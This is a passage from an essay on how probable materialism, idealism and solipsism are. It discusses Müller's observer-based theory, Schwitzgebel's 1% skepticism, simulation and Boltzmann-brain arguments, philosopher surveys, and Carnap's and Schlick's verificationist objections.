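Müller denies that the theory is solipsistic in the usual sense. Suppose I seem to live in a simple world that contains my friend Bob. I can use the laws of that world to calculate the chances of what Bob's brain will record next. Müller's law gives a separate set of chances for what happens to Bob from Bob's own point of view. In the bit model, the two sets of chances converge as Bob learns more, so if I will almost surely see him watch the sunrise, he will almost surely watch it. Müller also thinks the theory is as far from solipsism as it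 could be, because every self state exists as a mathematical pattern.

The two sets of chances can also differ. Suppose a computer simulates a simple world with a woman called Charlie in it, and the programmer puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. On the screen, Charlie will soon look astonished. But when the rabbit appears, her self state has not yet changed, and induction from it predicts an ordinary day without rabbits. According to Müller, Charlie herself will probably have that ordinary day, while the figure on the screen now represents an unlikely successor, who is just as conscious and remembers being Charlie. He used to call such successors "probabilistic zombies" and now calls them "changelings".

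Müller treats Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation and have false memories, the same way. He says you should never bet on being one, however many there are, because your memories make another ordinary day on Earth by far the most likely continuation.

Müller says that, despite its name, the theory is "not actually a form of idealism". Self states are abstract patterns, such as a digital description of the whole Earth, and very few of them are conscious. Evidence for the theory would therefore mostly raise the probability of a view that is neither materialism nor idealism.

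Such evidence would be hard to share. If the laws of physics are computable, the theory agrees with them in ordinary experiments. But it makes distinctive predictions about whether a dying patient who has his brain scanned and simulated will wake up in the simulation. He might find out, but no one else could, since a mere copy would also say that it had woken up. Müller suggests death as another private test, though he notes that the person might forget along the way what they were testing.

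### What the chances are chances of

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) contains the main criticism of the theory. In it, the philosopher Kelvin McQueen argues for a physical world and Müller replies. McQueen first objects that the second postulate assigns a probability to *you* moving from one state to another without explaining what you are.

Suppose a surgeon divides a patient's brain and puts each half in a new body. The theory gives the patient about an even chance of becoming either person. If a self is something extra that jumps from pattern to pattern, his self would have to jump into one body and leave the other without one, and nobody could tell which body had it. Similarly, if your sister's self made an unlikely jump while you were talking to her, it isn't clear who would be left in the conversation.

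Perhaps instead a self is just a series of states that belong together. Philosophers who hold this view usually say the states belong together because they are continuous in space and time, but Müller's patterns aren't in space or time. Psychological continuity doesn't select one series either, because states in which you read the next sentence, reread the first, or stop reading all have some chance of coming next. McQueen considers defining a self as the most probable series, but then nothing improbable could happen to anyone.

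Müller answers that the theory needs self states but not selves. If Alice and her copies go through n rounds of duplication, there are 2^n people at the end, all conscious and none with a special claim to be her. The chances describe what Alice should expect, and he compares them to the probabilities in quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what they mean.

The comparison is not very reassuring. Physicists can leave the meaning of quantum probabilities open because they can repeat an experiment and count the results. Müller concedes that in general nobody can do this with the chances in his theory, and that he needs to say more about what they are. If all of Alice's successors exist, it is hard to see what would make her more likely to become one than another.

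McQueen also points out that a self state includes unconscious information. If an insect's state can contain traces of the table's edge, a Boltzmann brain's state might contain traces of the chaos around it. Its disintegration would then be a likely continuation. Müller replies that nearly all such brains would be uncorrelated with their surroundings, because they form at random. He accepts that he hasn't yet explained how a person should predict her future when she can't know her whole self state.

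The bit model also has technical gaps. A string in the model only grows, so its observers never forget anything, and Müller is still looking for a version that allows forgetting. The model's probabilities depend on the choice of programming language. Müller accepts as predictions only the claims that hold for every universal computer, so the model doesn't give a definite probability for any particular next experience.

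### Putting the world back into the hypotheses

Kosoy and Alexander Appel go in the opposite direction from Müller. The purpose of their *infra-Bayesian physicalism* is to let an artificial agent form hypotheses about a physical world that contains the agent, instead of hypotheses about its own observations. (The first half of the name refers to their use of sets of probabilities.)

In Filan's interview, Kosoy illustrates the need for this with the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. An agent that weighs programs as explanations for its observations might take seriously the idea that a constant of physics changes whenever all the pixels are black. That condition takes very few digits to state in terms of pixels but would take a great many in terms of particles, and a physicist would dismiss the idea at once.

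In Kosoy and Appel's approach, each hypothesis describes the world from a bird's-eye view. The agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical world for places where that code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. This replaces the bridge rules and removes the advantage of laws that depend on what one camera happens to record.

A solipsist's laws depend on what one person happens to experience, so a similar approach would count against those laws. But it gives a materialist no advantage over an idealist who accepts physics, since the agent's code would run in the same places whether the computer was made of matter or of experience.

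## The numbers philosophers have given

None of the general methods (symmetry, simplicity and program length) gives solipsism a prior probability that everyone would have to accept. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2017) takes a less ambitious approach and estimates how likely he is to be radically mistaken in each of several particular ways.

Eric Schwitzgebel is about 99% confident that he is awake, that he isn't massively deluded, and that he has existed for decades in roughly the form he thinks. The remaining 1% covers every scenario in which a large part of what we ordinarily take for granted is false. He explains how he reached these figures in the 2014 draft of *1% Skepticism*.

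| Scenario | Credence |
|---|---|
| I am dreaming now | about 0.1% |
| I am in a small or unstable simulation | about 0.1% |
| I am badly wrong about my place in the universe | about 0.1% |
| Something I have overlooked or taken too lightly | small, no figure |
| All of these together | 0.1% to 1% |

Schwitzgebel allows an error of a factor of ten either way, so the total could be from 0.01% to 10%. Most of these scenarios are compatible with materialism, since a sleeper has a physical brain and a simulation may run on a physical computer. The 1% is therefore not a credence in idealism and shouldn't be subtracted from the probability of materialism.

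### Dreaming

In his office, Schwitzgebel asks how sure he is that he is awake. He sees his desk, hears the freeway, feels the keys under his fingers and remembers walking across campus after lunch. According to the theories he favours, dreams are sketchy, like the images in a daydream, so experience this detailed is good evidence that he is awake. He also thinks that in dreams printed words won't stay put and light switches don't change the lighting, and when he tries his light switch, it works. But some eminent researchers hold that dreams can feel exactly like waking life, and he seems to remember "false awakenings", in which he dreamed of ordinary surroundings and wrongly judged that he was awake.

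To get a number, he multiplies five figures:

- 20%, for the chance that he is wrong about what dreams are generally like
- 20%, for the chance that, if so, he often has dreams as mundane as an afternoon at the office
- 5%, because even then he would be awake during most experiences of this kind
- 50%, for philosophical doubts about how to assign credences in such cases
- 50%, "just to be skeptical about skepticism"

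The first two give 4%, and all five give 0.05%, which he describes as in the ballpark of 0.1%.

The last two figures are odd, because a doubt about how to assign credences could raise the answer as easily as lower it. But he wants only a rough estimate, and it matters more how much the answer depends on the first two figures. If both were 5%, the product would be 0.003%. If both were 50%, it would be 0.3%. People who disagree about where the answer falls in this hundredfold range are disagreeing about dreams, which they could learn more about.

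The number applies only to the possibility that someone is dreaming *now* and has a waking life to return to. Russell's hypothesis that the whole of life is a dream is different, and facts about sleep are not evidence for or against it.

### Simulations

In 2003 Nick Bostrom gave a much larger number for the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. He imagined a civilisation that could cheaply run vast numbers of "ancestor simulations", containing conscious people with experiences like ours. There are three possibilities:

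1. Such civilisations never arise.
2. They arise but choose not to run many ancestor simulations.
3. They arise and run so many that simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else.

Bostrom suggested giving the three possibilities roughly equal weight. If, under the third possibility, there are a thousand simulated people for every person who isn't simulated, someone who can't tell which kind she is should be 99.9% confident that she is simulated. Under the first two she almost certainly isn't, so her overall credence should be about one third. Godfrey-Smith (2023) reports that Chalmers gives scenarios of this kind about 25%.

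The argument applies the principle of indifference twice, once to the three possibilities and once to the people. The first use has the usual problem that the probabilities depend on how the options are divided. Someone who asks first whether such civilisations arise, and then whether they run the simulations, could assign the possibilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which lowers the answer to a quarter.

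The second use assumes that simulated people and others are in the same position to judge. Wolfgang Schwarz asks us to suppose that our knowledge of physics and computing makes it very probable that there will be simulated people in the future, and very improbable that there are any now. Since we know we aren't in the future, the same information that makes simulated people likely implies that we aren't among them. Schwarz concludes that arguments of this kind must contain a mistake, though he doesn't find it obvious where it is. Another possibility is that the philosopher John Searle is right that no digital computer could be conscious, in which case a person who has experiences isn't a program running on one.

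Schwitzgebel accepts these concerns as legitimate but denies that they justify a credence of zero. He then leaves out most of the simulations Bostrom had in mind, because cups, rivers and other people might still exist in a large, stable simulation, as they do for Berkeley, and most ordinary beliefs could be true. Those beliefs would be false if the simulation started a few minutes ago or contained only one room. Philosophers who take simulations seriously tend to assume large and lasting ones. Schwitzgebel sees little reason for this optimism, since copying people from a template into small worlds might be as easy as letting them evolve over billions of simulated years.

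Schwitzgebel doesn't list the factors behind his 0.1%. It could be a 1% chance that we are in a simulation multiplied by a 10% chance that the simulation is small or unstable. If we start from Bostrom's one third instead, the same 10% gives about 3%, so Schwitzgebel must either strongly doubt Bostrom's argument or think the chance that a simulation is small or unstable is much lower than 10%.

### Boltzmann brains

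The third scenario comes from physics. A gas left alone spreads out and becomes disordered, but its particles keep moving, and very occasionally they form an ordered arrangement by chance. Given enough time, they could form a brain, called a Boltzmann brain after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our whole region of the universe might be a chance fluctuation. Small fluctuations are enormously more common than large ones, so if a fluctuation had produced us, a lone brain would be far more likely than a galaxy.

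Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates that Boltzmann brains form at a rate of e^(−10^66), which is so low that we can ignore them in a universe as young as ours. But a universe that kept fluctuating for e^(10^122) seconds would produce so many that ordinary observers would be a negligible minority, even if there were 10^124 of them. The standard model of cosmology arguably predicts a universe that lasts long enough for this, although Carroll thinks its distant future may be free of such fluctuations.

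A person can't rule out being a fluctuation by observing that she has arms and legs, or that her telescope still picks up radiation from the Big Bang when she checks it a second time. In a universe full of fluctuations, nearly everyone who remembers checking a telescope twice is a fluctuation with a false memory.

Schwitzgebel doesn't know how many Boltzmann brains the universe contains, and he doubts that current cosmology is settled enough for anyone to be very sure. He adds some theological possibilities, such as a god who made the world as a practice sketch, or an adolescent god who enjoys watching us fight "like ants in a jar". He suggests a probability of about 0.1% for all such errors together.

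### Why solipsism has no figure of its own

Schwitzgebel includes radical solipsism among the scenarios that his 1% covers, but he never gives it its own number. It presumably belongs with the possibilities he may have taken too lightly, where he also puts the hypothesis that aliens removed his brain last night and are feeding it false experiences. He sees no good reason to give the alien hypothesis even 0.0001%, because he knows of no evidence for it. In his blog post *Credence-First Skepticism* (2022), he says that we have to study dreams and simulations to judge how likely they are, and that philosophers who concentrate on the brain in a vat miss what is gripping about scepticism.

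His three main estimates start from the facts that people dream every night, that computers have become much more powerful, and that physics allows matter to fluctuate. New facts could change the estimates. He should lower the first if sleep researchers showed that nobody ever dreams of a stable page of print, and the third if someone proved that the universe will stop fluctuating before any brains form.

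No one can do this for a solipsism tailored to match materialism, because it predicts the same findings in sleep research and cosmology. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, call a hypothesis *data-independent* if no data could confirm or refute it, and they suggest that most versions of solipsism arguably are. They are content to leave such hypotheses in a "grey ocean of nonsense", along with elves that hide too well to be found. This doesn't give solipsism a probability either, though it may be sensible practice for physicists.

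### Evidence that discredits itself

If I am a Boltzmann brain, I have never read any physics, and my apparent knowledge of fluctuations is itself the result of a fluctuation, so I have no reason to trust it. Carroll calls theories in which most observers are such brains "cognitively unstable", because nobody can believe one and also have good reason to believe it. He recommends giving these theories a prior of zero, or very close to it, though he doesn't conclude that they are false. His reasons are partly practical, since a person who accepted such a theory would have to stop trusting science.

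Rovelli and Wolpert set out the difficulty in more detail:

1. The standard argument that we are probably Boltzmann brains relies on our present data and on the laws of physics.
2. Laws connect what happens at different times, so we can learn them only if our records of the past are reliable.
3. If our records are reliable, we are not Boltzmann brains.
4. If they aren't, we have no reason to accept the laws, and the argument can't start.

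This defeats the argument, but the conclusion might still be true. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, emphasise this and take no side. The laws describe how entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to change from whatever moment we take as given. If we take only the present, with its low entropy, as given, entropy was probably higher in the past, and we are a fluctuation. If we take a highly ordered Big Bang as given, the past was much as we remember it. The paper shows that the laws don't determine which moment to choose, so the choice depends on our priors.

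Rovelli and Wolpert choose a moment in between and imagine that the fluctuation happened exactly 500 years ago. Disorder would have increased ever since, so our own memories would be reliable, and only the apparent traces of earlier times would be misleading. This hypothesis doesn't undermine itself, and no data could refute it.

Cosmologists still treat Boltzmann brains as a fault in a theory. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) requires its model to contain fewer of them than ordinary observers. In a blog post, *Waterfall Skepticism* (2013), Schwitzgebel wondered whether this attitude comes more from fear of scepticism than from sound reasoning. (Müller's theory, as McQueen and Müller present it, avoids the problem by denying that anyone is located in a universe in the first place.)

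Schwitzgebel replies to the objection with an example. Suppose everything you know about the outside world comes from video feeds, and one day they show evidence that they are unreliable. It would be absurd to dismiss this evidence as self-defeating and go on trusting the feeds completely. He agrees that a credence above 50% in being a Boltzmann brain is probably unstable, but he thinks a small one isn't.

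This reply seems right about dreams. Someone who is 99.9% confident that she is awake can rely on almost everything she remembers about dreaming, including her reasons for the remaining 0.1% of doubt. If she were 60% confident that she was asleep, she would have to distrust most of her reasons for thinking so. The reply works less well for Boltzmann brains. Someone who suspects the feeds can't use them to work out how often they are wrong, and in the same way she can't use physics to work out how far to trust the records on which physics depends. She can justify *some* doubt, but 0.1% is then mostly a prior, which makes it more like a number for solipsism than Schwitzgebel's table suggests.

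Pittard argues that evidence that there will be vast numbers of Boltzmann brains can be a serious sceptical worry even if it gives no one reason to think they are at all likely to be one.

### What to do about a 1% doubt

Schwitzgebel thinks that a 1% sceptic should live slightly differently. While he was revising the part of the paper about dreams, he was walking across an empty campus to the library, and he spread his arms and jumped to see whether he could fly. All the reading about dreams had raised his credence that he was dreaming to perhaps 0.3%. He later worked out the values like this:

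| | If dreaming (0.3%) | If awake (99.7%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 50% chance of flying (+100), 50% of not flying (−1.05) | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| Keep walking | −1 | 0 | −0.003 |

The large reward for flying outweighs the small embarrassment of failing, but with these values that holds only if the chance of dreaming is above about 0.2%. At his usual 0.1%, he should have kept walking.

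On another day he was undecided between weeding the garden and rereading Borges. The benefits of weeding would come later, while the book would be enjoyable straight away. If he gives both a total value of 3, a 1% chance that the world is not as it seems and might not last reduces the value of reading to 2.995 and of weeding to 2.980. He read the book, though he admits that he may have been looking for an excuse, and he doesn't recommend spending one's retirement savings in Las Vegas.

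The same reasoning can produce conclusions that nobody acts on. During a bumpy descent into New York, he put his chance of dying in a crash at one in a million. His credence that he was in a short-lived simulation was about one in a thousand, and in many of those simulations he would also die soon. By his own figures, the simulation was by far the greater danger, but this neither alarmed nor comforted him.

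He did change his mind about God. He used to be about 99.9% confident that there is none, about as sure as he was that his car was still where he had parked it. If he gives sceptical scenarios a 1% probability, and a tenth or more of those involve a god, he can't stay that confident. The people running a simulation could also work miracles in it and would count as gods for most purposes. He now calls himself an agnostic, though he says a 1% sceptic needn't put the probability that gods exist above 2%.

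### Whether to treat other people differently

Other people exist in only some sceptical scenarios, so Schwitzgebel's figures leave him with a small doubt about whether his family is real. He finds this uncomfortable to say. He told his teenage son "I'm almost certain that you exist", but it could only be a joke. He thinks saying something similar to his seriously ill father would distance them from each other. He prefers to invite the other person to doubt *him* too.

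There is a simple argument that such doubts shouldn't affect how we treat anyone. My cruelty hurts somebody else if solipsism is false, and there is nobody else to hurt if it is true. So I should act as though other people are real, however probable I think solipsism is.

This argument works perfectly when being kind requires no sacrifice. When it does, I make the sacrifice whether or not anyone else exists, but the benefit arrives only if they do. Suppose I care about a stranger's welfare as much as my own, and I can give up 1 unit of mine to give her some larger amount. If I were certain she existed, I should do it for anything over 1 unit. With a 1% credence in solipsism, she would have to gain more than about 1.01 units, and with a 90% credence, more than 10. At the level Schwitzgebel recommends, the argument is almost exactly right, and the doubt could change my decision only when it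 was already very close. The argument wouldn't help much if someone was 90% sure of solipsism and wanted to keep her moral views as they were.

### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The table gives the wording of two questions and the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer, from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

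| Question | Answers | Other | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "External world: idealism, skepticism, or non-skeptical realism?" | Idealism 6.6%, skepticism 5.4%, non-skeptical realism 79.5% | 11.6% | 1,764 |
| "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% | 16.6% | 1,733 |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because people could choose more than one answer.

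These answers don't match the three hypotheses very well. An idealist who thinks that electrons exist independently of us and consist of experience could reasonably answer "non-skeptical realism" to the first question and "non-physicalism" to the second, so the 6.6% may leave out some idealists who hold the version Chalmers finds most plausible. Physicalism about the mind is also narrower than materialism, since a person can hold it and still believe in abstract numbers. Solipsism wasn't on the list. The closest question was about which groups have conscious members. Only two of the 1,092 people who answered it (0.18%) rejected or leaned against the view that adult humans are conscious, and a solipsist who considered herself an adult human would presumably have accepted it.

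A share of philosophers isn't a probability either. If every philosopher had a credence of 0.6 in physicalism, they might all say they leaned towards it, and the survey result would be 100%. The 52% could include people who are nearly certain and people who are barely persuaded.

### Whether their opinion is evidence

The survey can't change the odds between materialism and a version of idealism or solipsism tailored to predict the same experiences, because all three predict that a reader would see the same survey results.

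Expert opinion can still be useful when experts have done reasoning that I haven't. I should believe a mathematician who has worked out the billionth digit of pi, for example, and philosophers might similarly have noticed that one view has a hidden flaw or is simpler than it looks. But we trust mathematicians because other people check their calculations and nearly always agree. No one has a comparable way of checking philosophers on this subject, and the organisers of the survey don't claim that its results are a guide to the truth.

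Philosophers who agree on an answer often disagree about why it is right. Nearly 80% reject both idealism and scepticism about the external world, but when they were asked for the strongest response to scepticism, no answer got more than 23%. The two most popular were the pragmatic response and the abductive one, which appeals to the best explanation of experience. Anyone relying on the majority's reasoning would therefore have to choose among several arguments. And 70% of those who answered another question said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, so most philosophers wouldn't consider a view mistaken just because a minority holds it.

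Schwitzgebel goes further in the chapter "Universal Bizarreness and Universal Dubiety" of *The Weirdness of the World*. He argues that every well-developed theory of the mind's place in the world conflicts with common sense somewhere, and that none has evidence strong enough to compel belief. In another chapter, he argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. If he is right, a materialist can't dismiss idealism for being bizarre, and a poll that mostly records what philosophers find incredible is weak evidence. But his argument doesn't make the theories equally probable, since two theories can both be doubtful when one has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.05.

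The philosopher Mark Walker argues that disagreement can be a reason to disbelieve a view, which is stronger than suspending judgment. Suppose three well-informed groups defend three views, only one of which can be true, and I have no independent reason to think my group reasons better than the others. If I give them equal weight, each view gets a probability of 1/3. Each is then more likely to be false than true, so I should *disbelieve* all three, including my own. If there were only two views, equal weight would suggest suspending judgment instead. Disbelieving all three is consistent, just as I can expect each ticket in a lottery to lose while knowing that one will win.

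The argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives each view equal weight, so the result depends on how we count the views. Materialism gets 1/2 if the options are materialism and everything else, but 1/4 if they are materialism, dualism, idealism and neutral monism. Counting philosophers instead of views gives physicalism about 52%, which is just enough to escape Walker's conclusion, but also allowing a 10% chance that the whole profession is wrong lowers it to about 47%. Solipsism gets a low probability however we count, because almost nobody defends it, though a solipsist would object that counting defenders assumes other people exist.

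## The argument that the hypotheses say nothing different

The PhilPapers question about the external world treats idealism and realism as different answers, but Rudolf Carnap argued in 1928 that neither makes a claim. If he was right, nobody can work out how probable materialism, idealism or solipsism is, because none of them claims anything that a person could be more or less confident in.

### Two geographers

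The argument begins with a test of meaning from *The Meaning Criterion*, part of Carnap's *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928). Carnap holds that a statement has "factual content" only if we can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its denial. "There is a three-legged table in the next room" passes, because anyone can go and look. "There is a shade of red that terrifies people who see it" also passes, because we can describe what finding that shade would be like, even though nobody knows how to look for it.

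Carnap thinks the sentence "Jupiter is sitting in this cloud, though nothing we could perceive would reveal him" is meaningless. If we accept it as meaningful, he thinks, we have no good reason to reject "this rock is sad", then "this triangle is virtuous", "Berlin horse blue" and finally "bu ba bi".

He then imagines two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a certain mountain exists or is only a legend. They reach the same conclusion and agree about the mountain's position, shape and height. They disagree only when they start talking as philosophers. The realist insists that the mountain is also real, while the idealist replies that only their perceptions of it are. (A solipsist would say "only *my* perceptions".) Neither can describe an experiment that would support one side, so Carnap concludes that their dispute has no factual content. He suspects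 that the realist is expressing a feeling, such as that the mountain resists his will.

A credence has to be in a claim that could be true or false, so nobody can be 60% confident in a meaningless string like "bu ba bi". Giving realism a probability of 0 would be just as wrong, because that would treat it as false, and Carnap thinks it is neither true nor false.

In a milder version of the argument, both geographers make a meaningful claim, but they make the same claim in different words, like two people who report the temperature as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It would be a mistake to give the first report a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.3, because both must have the same probability.

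### Choosing a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Carnap approached the dispute through language. To talk about a new kind of thing, people need a *framework*, a set of rules for using the new words. Someone who has accepted the framework for ordinary objects can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on her desk and answer by looking. Carnap called this an internal question. An external question is about the framework as a whole, for instance whether the entire world of things is real. He thought philosophers had argued about this for centuries without success because the question was "framed in a wrong way". To be real, in the scientific sense, is to have a place in the framework, and the framework can't have a place in itself.

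The remaining question is the practical one of which language to use. An idealist who prefers to talk about perceptions may have chosen an inconvenient language, but she hasn't made a false claim. Being 99% confident that talking about objects is more useful wouldn't give someone a probability for materialism, since Berkeley also recommended talking about tables in the ordinary way.

Bradley (2017), in *Carnap's epistemological critique of metaphysics*, asks why a philosopher couldn't introduce another sense of "real" that applies to the whole framework. Bradley finds no answer in Carnap's 1950 paper and concludes that Carnap was relying on the argument about the geographers, which he cites there. So the distinction between internal and external questions doesn't seem to give us a separate reason to think the three hypotheses are empty.

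### Schlick's castle

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, gave a different version of the argument in a reply to the physicist Max Planck. According to Shaffer's *Introduction* to their exchange, Planck had supervised Schlick's doctorate and held that science has to assume realism.

Schlick (1932), in *Positivism and Realism*, answers that nobody denies the external world in the ordinary sense. If someone tells us that there is a castle in the park, we know how to check. We can also tell that it was there last night when nobody was looking, because no one could have built it since this morning. Schlick thinks that a philosopher who then adds that the castle has a "transcendent" reality expresses only a feeling. He considers it absurd to suspect that people with his views can't be good parents because their children would be mere complexes of their own sense impressions, and they would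 have no reason to provide for them after they themselves die.

Schlick treats realism more favourably than Carnap does. In *Meaning and verification* (1936), he considers the claim that the stars would continue in their courses if all minds disappeared. Nobody could check this in practice, but he thinks we have excellent evidence for it, because people's deaths affect the stars no more than a change of government in China does. On this reading, the external world's existence has a probability close to 1. But an idealist who accepts physics also expects the stars to continue without people, so this high probability doesn't favour materialism over her idealism.

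He calls solipsism nonsense. He thinks the solipsist's sentence "I can feel only my own pain" has two possible meanings. It could mean that I feel pain only when this particular body is hurt. That is true, but it might have been false, since we can imagine a world in which I felt pain whenever my friend cut his finger. The solipsist wouldn't accept this as a counterexample, because she would say the pain in his finger was still *hers*. But if she would call any pain "mine", the word adds nothing, and her sentence rules nothing out.

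This is a good objection to one argument for solipsism, but the solipsist can state her conclusion without the word "my". Suppose that my friend and I both seem to have toothache. A solipsist believes that there is one toothache, and everyone else believes that there are two. Schlick's point about ownership doesn't remove this disagreement about the number of toothaches.

### Whether the test excludes too much

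Critics often object that such tests exclude meaningful claims about the remote past. A particular dinosaur either sneezed on a particular morning or didn't, even though no trace remains. A test that required evidence today would count the claim that it sneezed as meaningless.

Carnap and Schlick avoid this problem because their requirements are so weak. For Carnap, it is enough that we can conceive of seeing the dinosaur sneeze. Schlick requires only that verification be *logically* possible, meaning that we can describe it without contradicting ourselves. No one had seen the far side of the moon when he wrote, but he thought that claims about it would be meaningful even if the laws of nature made it impossible to travel there. He also gives "Wait until you die!" as a way to test whether a person survives her own death, which he accepts is possible.

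Some conceivable experiences would support Berkeley's idealism over materialism as most people hold it. A person who died might meet a mind that explained how it had produced all her sensations, and proved it by changing them on request. This is at least as conceivable as surviving death. A materialist can avoid the result only by tailoring her hypothesis to predict the same experience, perhaps as part of a simulation. Carnap's objection therefore applies to versions made empirically equivalent, not to every form of idealism or materialism.

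Those tailored versions are also a problem for the test. The statement "this mountain is 3,000 metres high, and everything is fundamentally mental" has factual content by Carnap's definition, because a conceivable experience would support its denial. A surveyor might measure the mountain at 2,000 metres, for example. Idealism combined with the laws of physics passes the test in the same way. Carnap could require each part of a statement to pass separately, but that might exclude many statements about electrons, which have testable consequences only when physicists combine them with statements about their instruments.

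A more basic objection is that people can understand a claim without knowing of any test for it. Carnap himself says that when a statement contains only familiar concepts, its meaning comes from them. "Nothing exists except my own experience" contains no unfamiliar concepts. He and Schlick would answer that familiar words can combine to make nonsense, as when someone asks to visit a country where the sky is "three times as blue" as in England. But we know that if solipsism is true, my friend has no toothache, while we don't know what would follow if a sky were three times as blue.

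Schlick denied that his principle was a theory, and said it only described how people give words meaning in science and everyday life. If it is a description, the solipsist's intelligible sentence is a counterexample, and if it is instead a recommendation, she is free to decline it. Other members of the movement came to want a less strict test of meaning. In a passage that Neuber quotes, Herbert Feigl recalls regretting that Schlick had given up his early realism, and says that he and others restored a form of realism by loosening the test.

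### Lack of meaning or lack of evidence

Bradley agrees that the test of meaning has failed, but thinks Carnap's argument survives without it. On his reading, the real problem with the geographers' dispute is that no conceivable evidence would support one side over the other, so neither geographer can justify his side. This is essentially the underdetermination argument.

Bradley applies it to pairs of specific hypotheses because almost any single claim can be testable for somebody. If I already believe that seeing a red flash means 19 angels can dance on the head of a pin, then a red flash is evidence about angels. A pair of empirically equivalent hypotheses avoids this problem because a red flash is equally probable on both.

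Carnap's own words give this reading some support. In 1950 he wrote that he couldn't think of any evidence that both philosophers would regard as relevant and that would at least "make one of the opposite theses more probable than the other". But historians disagree about how to read him. *Would Carnap Have Tolerated Modern Metaphysics?* (Cohen and Marschall 2023) argues that his later criticism of metaphysics was based on values.

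If the geographers' sentences have no meaning, no one can have a credence in either. If they lack only evidence, each geographer can have a credence, but it is difficult to justify from priors. Bradley thinks appealing to priors is the best way to defend metaphysics, but that it requires a long argument. The metaphysician must show that some priors are more rational than others, that the rules for choosing them are precise enough to weigh one kind of simplicity against another, and that these rules apply outside science. Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*, a standard source for the idea that reason constrains priors, offers her some help.

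A person may also be unsure whether the question is empty. If she gives that possibility a probability of 0.2, she has to reduce each of her other probabilities by a fifth, just as she would to make room for dualism. A moderate suspicion that Carnap was right therefore doesn't change the odds between the three views.

### Tables made of bits

Carnap thought that once the geographers agree about the mountain, they have nothing left to disagree about. Chalmers (2003) argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that they may still disagree about a great deal, though less about whether the mountain exists than we might expect.

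In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in vats and connect their brains to a computer simulation of a city. Chalmers considers the hypothesis that I have always been in such a simulation. Most people would say that I would then have no real hands and would never have sat at a real table. Chalmers thinks that the hypothesis amounts to three claims about an ordinary world:

- Physical processes consist of computations, so that there is a level of bits beneath the electrons.
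- Beings outside our space and time created our universe.
- My mind is also outside our space and time, but it interacts with my body.

None of these claims implies that there are no tables. People who believe that a god created the world still believe in tables, and so did Descartes, who believed that his mind was outside space. If physicists discovered bits beneath electrons, they would conclude that tables are made of bits.

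Chalmers argues that someone in a vat who thinks "I have hair" can be right even if the head in the vat is bald, because she has always used the word "hair" for something in the simulation, and she has that. Whether she is right depends on her history. If someone connected me to a simulation yesterday and I now seem to be in a Las Vegas casino, my belief that I am in Las Vegas is false, because I learned the name outside the simulation.

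Vogel wanted to show that the sceptic's explanation, which replaces objects with computer files, is worse than the ordinary one. Chalmers would say that if the files interact as the objects would and cause our experiences of them, the objects are made of those files. The same applies to Berkeley's idealism, with God's mind in place of the computer. On this view, there are tables whether materialism or idealism is true, so if materialism has probability 0.6 and idealism 0.3, the probability that there are tables is at least 0.9.

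Chalmers's argument doesn't cover radical solipsism. He extends it to a lifelong dream, but only because some hidden part of the dreamer's mind produces the dream, and the radical solipsist denies that there is a hidden part. Her view is closer to what he calls the Chaos Hypothesis, on which my experiences have no causes and are orderly by a gigantic coincidence. He agrees that there would then be no external world. A solipsist who adds laws governing her experiences avoids the coincidence, but her glimpses of a table still have no common source that could count as the table.

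In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers (2024) still maintains that objects in a simulation are real, and replies to Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who both argue against this. One could object that a table must have a certain shape and position, and nothing in the computer is arranged that way. Chalmers replies that some physicists already suspect that space emerges from something non-spatial, and that they would still believe tables exist if this turned out to be true.

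### Comparing the hypotheses in pairs

Chalmers allows that two hypotheses can agree about every table and still differ in content. The three hypotheses compare as follows when they all predict the same experiences.

| | Materialism | Idealism with the same laws | Radical solipsism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the candle burn in the empty room? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do other people feel pain? | Yes | Yes | No |
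| What is the candle made of? | Something other than experience | Experience | There is no candle, only my glimpses |

Solipsism differs from idealism and materialism on whether anybody else feels anything, and it is very hard to call this an empty question, though Carnap did in 1928. He held that "A is joyful" has the same content as a statement about A's face, words and movements, and that anything more is just the speaker picturing joy she has felt herself.

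Carnap's rule gives the wrong result when other people talk about my pain. When my friend says that I am in pain, the rule implies that she is describing only my winces and groans. But I also feel the pain. If my winces can come with a feeling that she can't observe, then hers can come with one that I can't observe, and if they do, the solipsist is wrong.

A medical example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a surgeon gives a patient drugs that paralyse her and erase her memory of the operation, but may not stop the pain. Afterwards neither she nor anyone else may be able to find out whether she suffered. Everyone involved still understands the question, and the surgeon would be right to worry about it.

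Solipsism might even have factual content by Carnap's test, depending on whose experiences count. If anyone's experiences count, the patient's agony would support the claim that she suffered, and my friend's toothache would refute my solipsism. Solipsism lacks factual content only if no one else's experiences count, and someone who isn't already a solipsist has little reason to accept that restriction.

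Carnap later discussed other minds with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Bitbol (2004), in *The problem of other minds*, reports that Schrödinger thought science couldn't test whether they exist, while Carnap thought it could. Bitbol thinks science doesn't need the hypothesis that other minds exist, because scientists communicate on the assumption that they could change places. This may be true of science, but a solipsist could communicate in the same way in a laboratory and still wonder whether her colleagues have minds.

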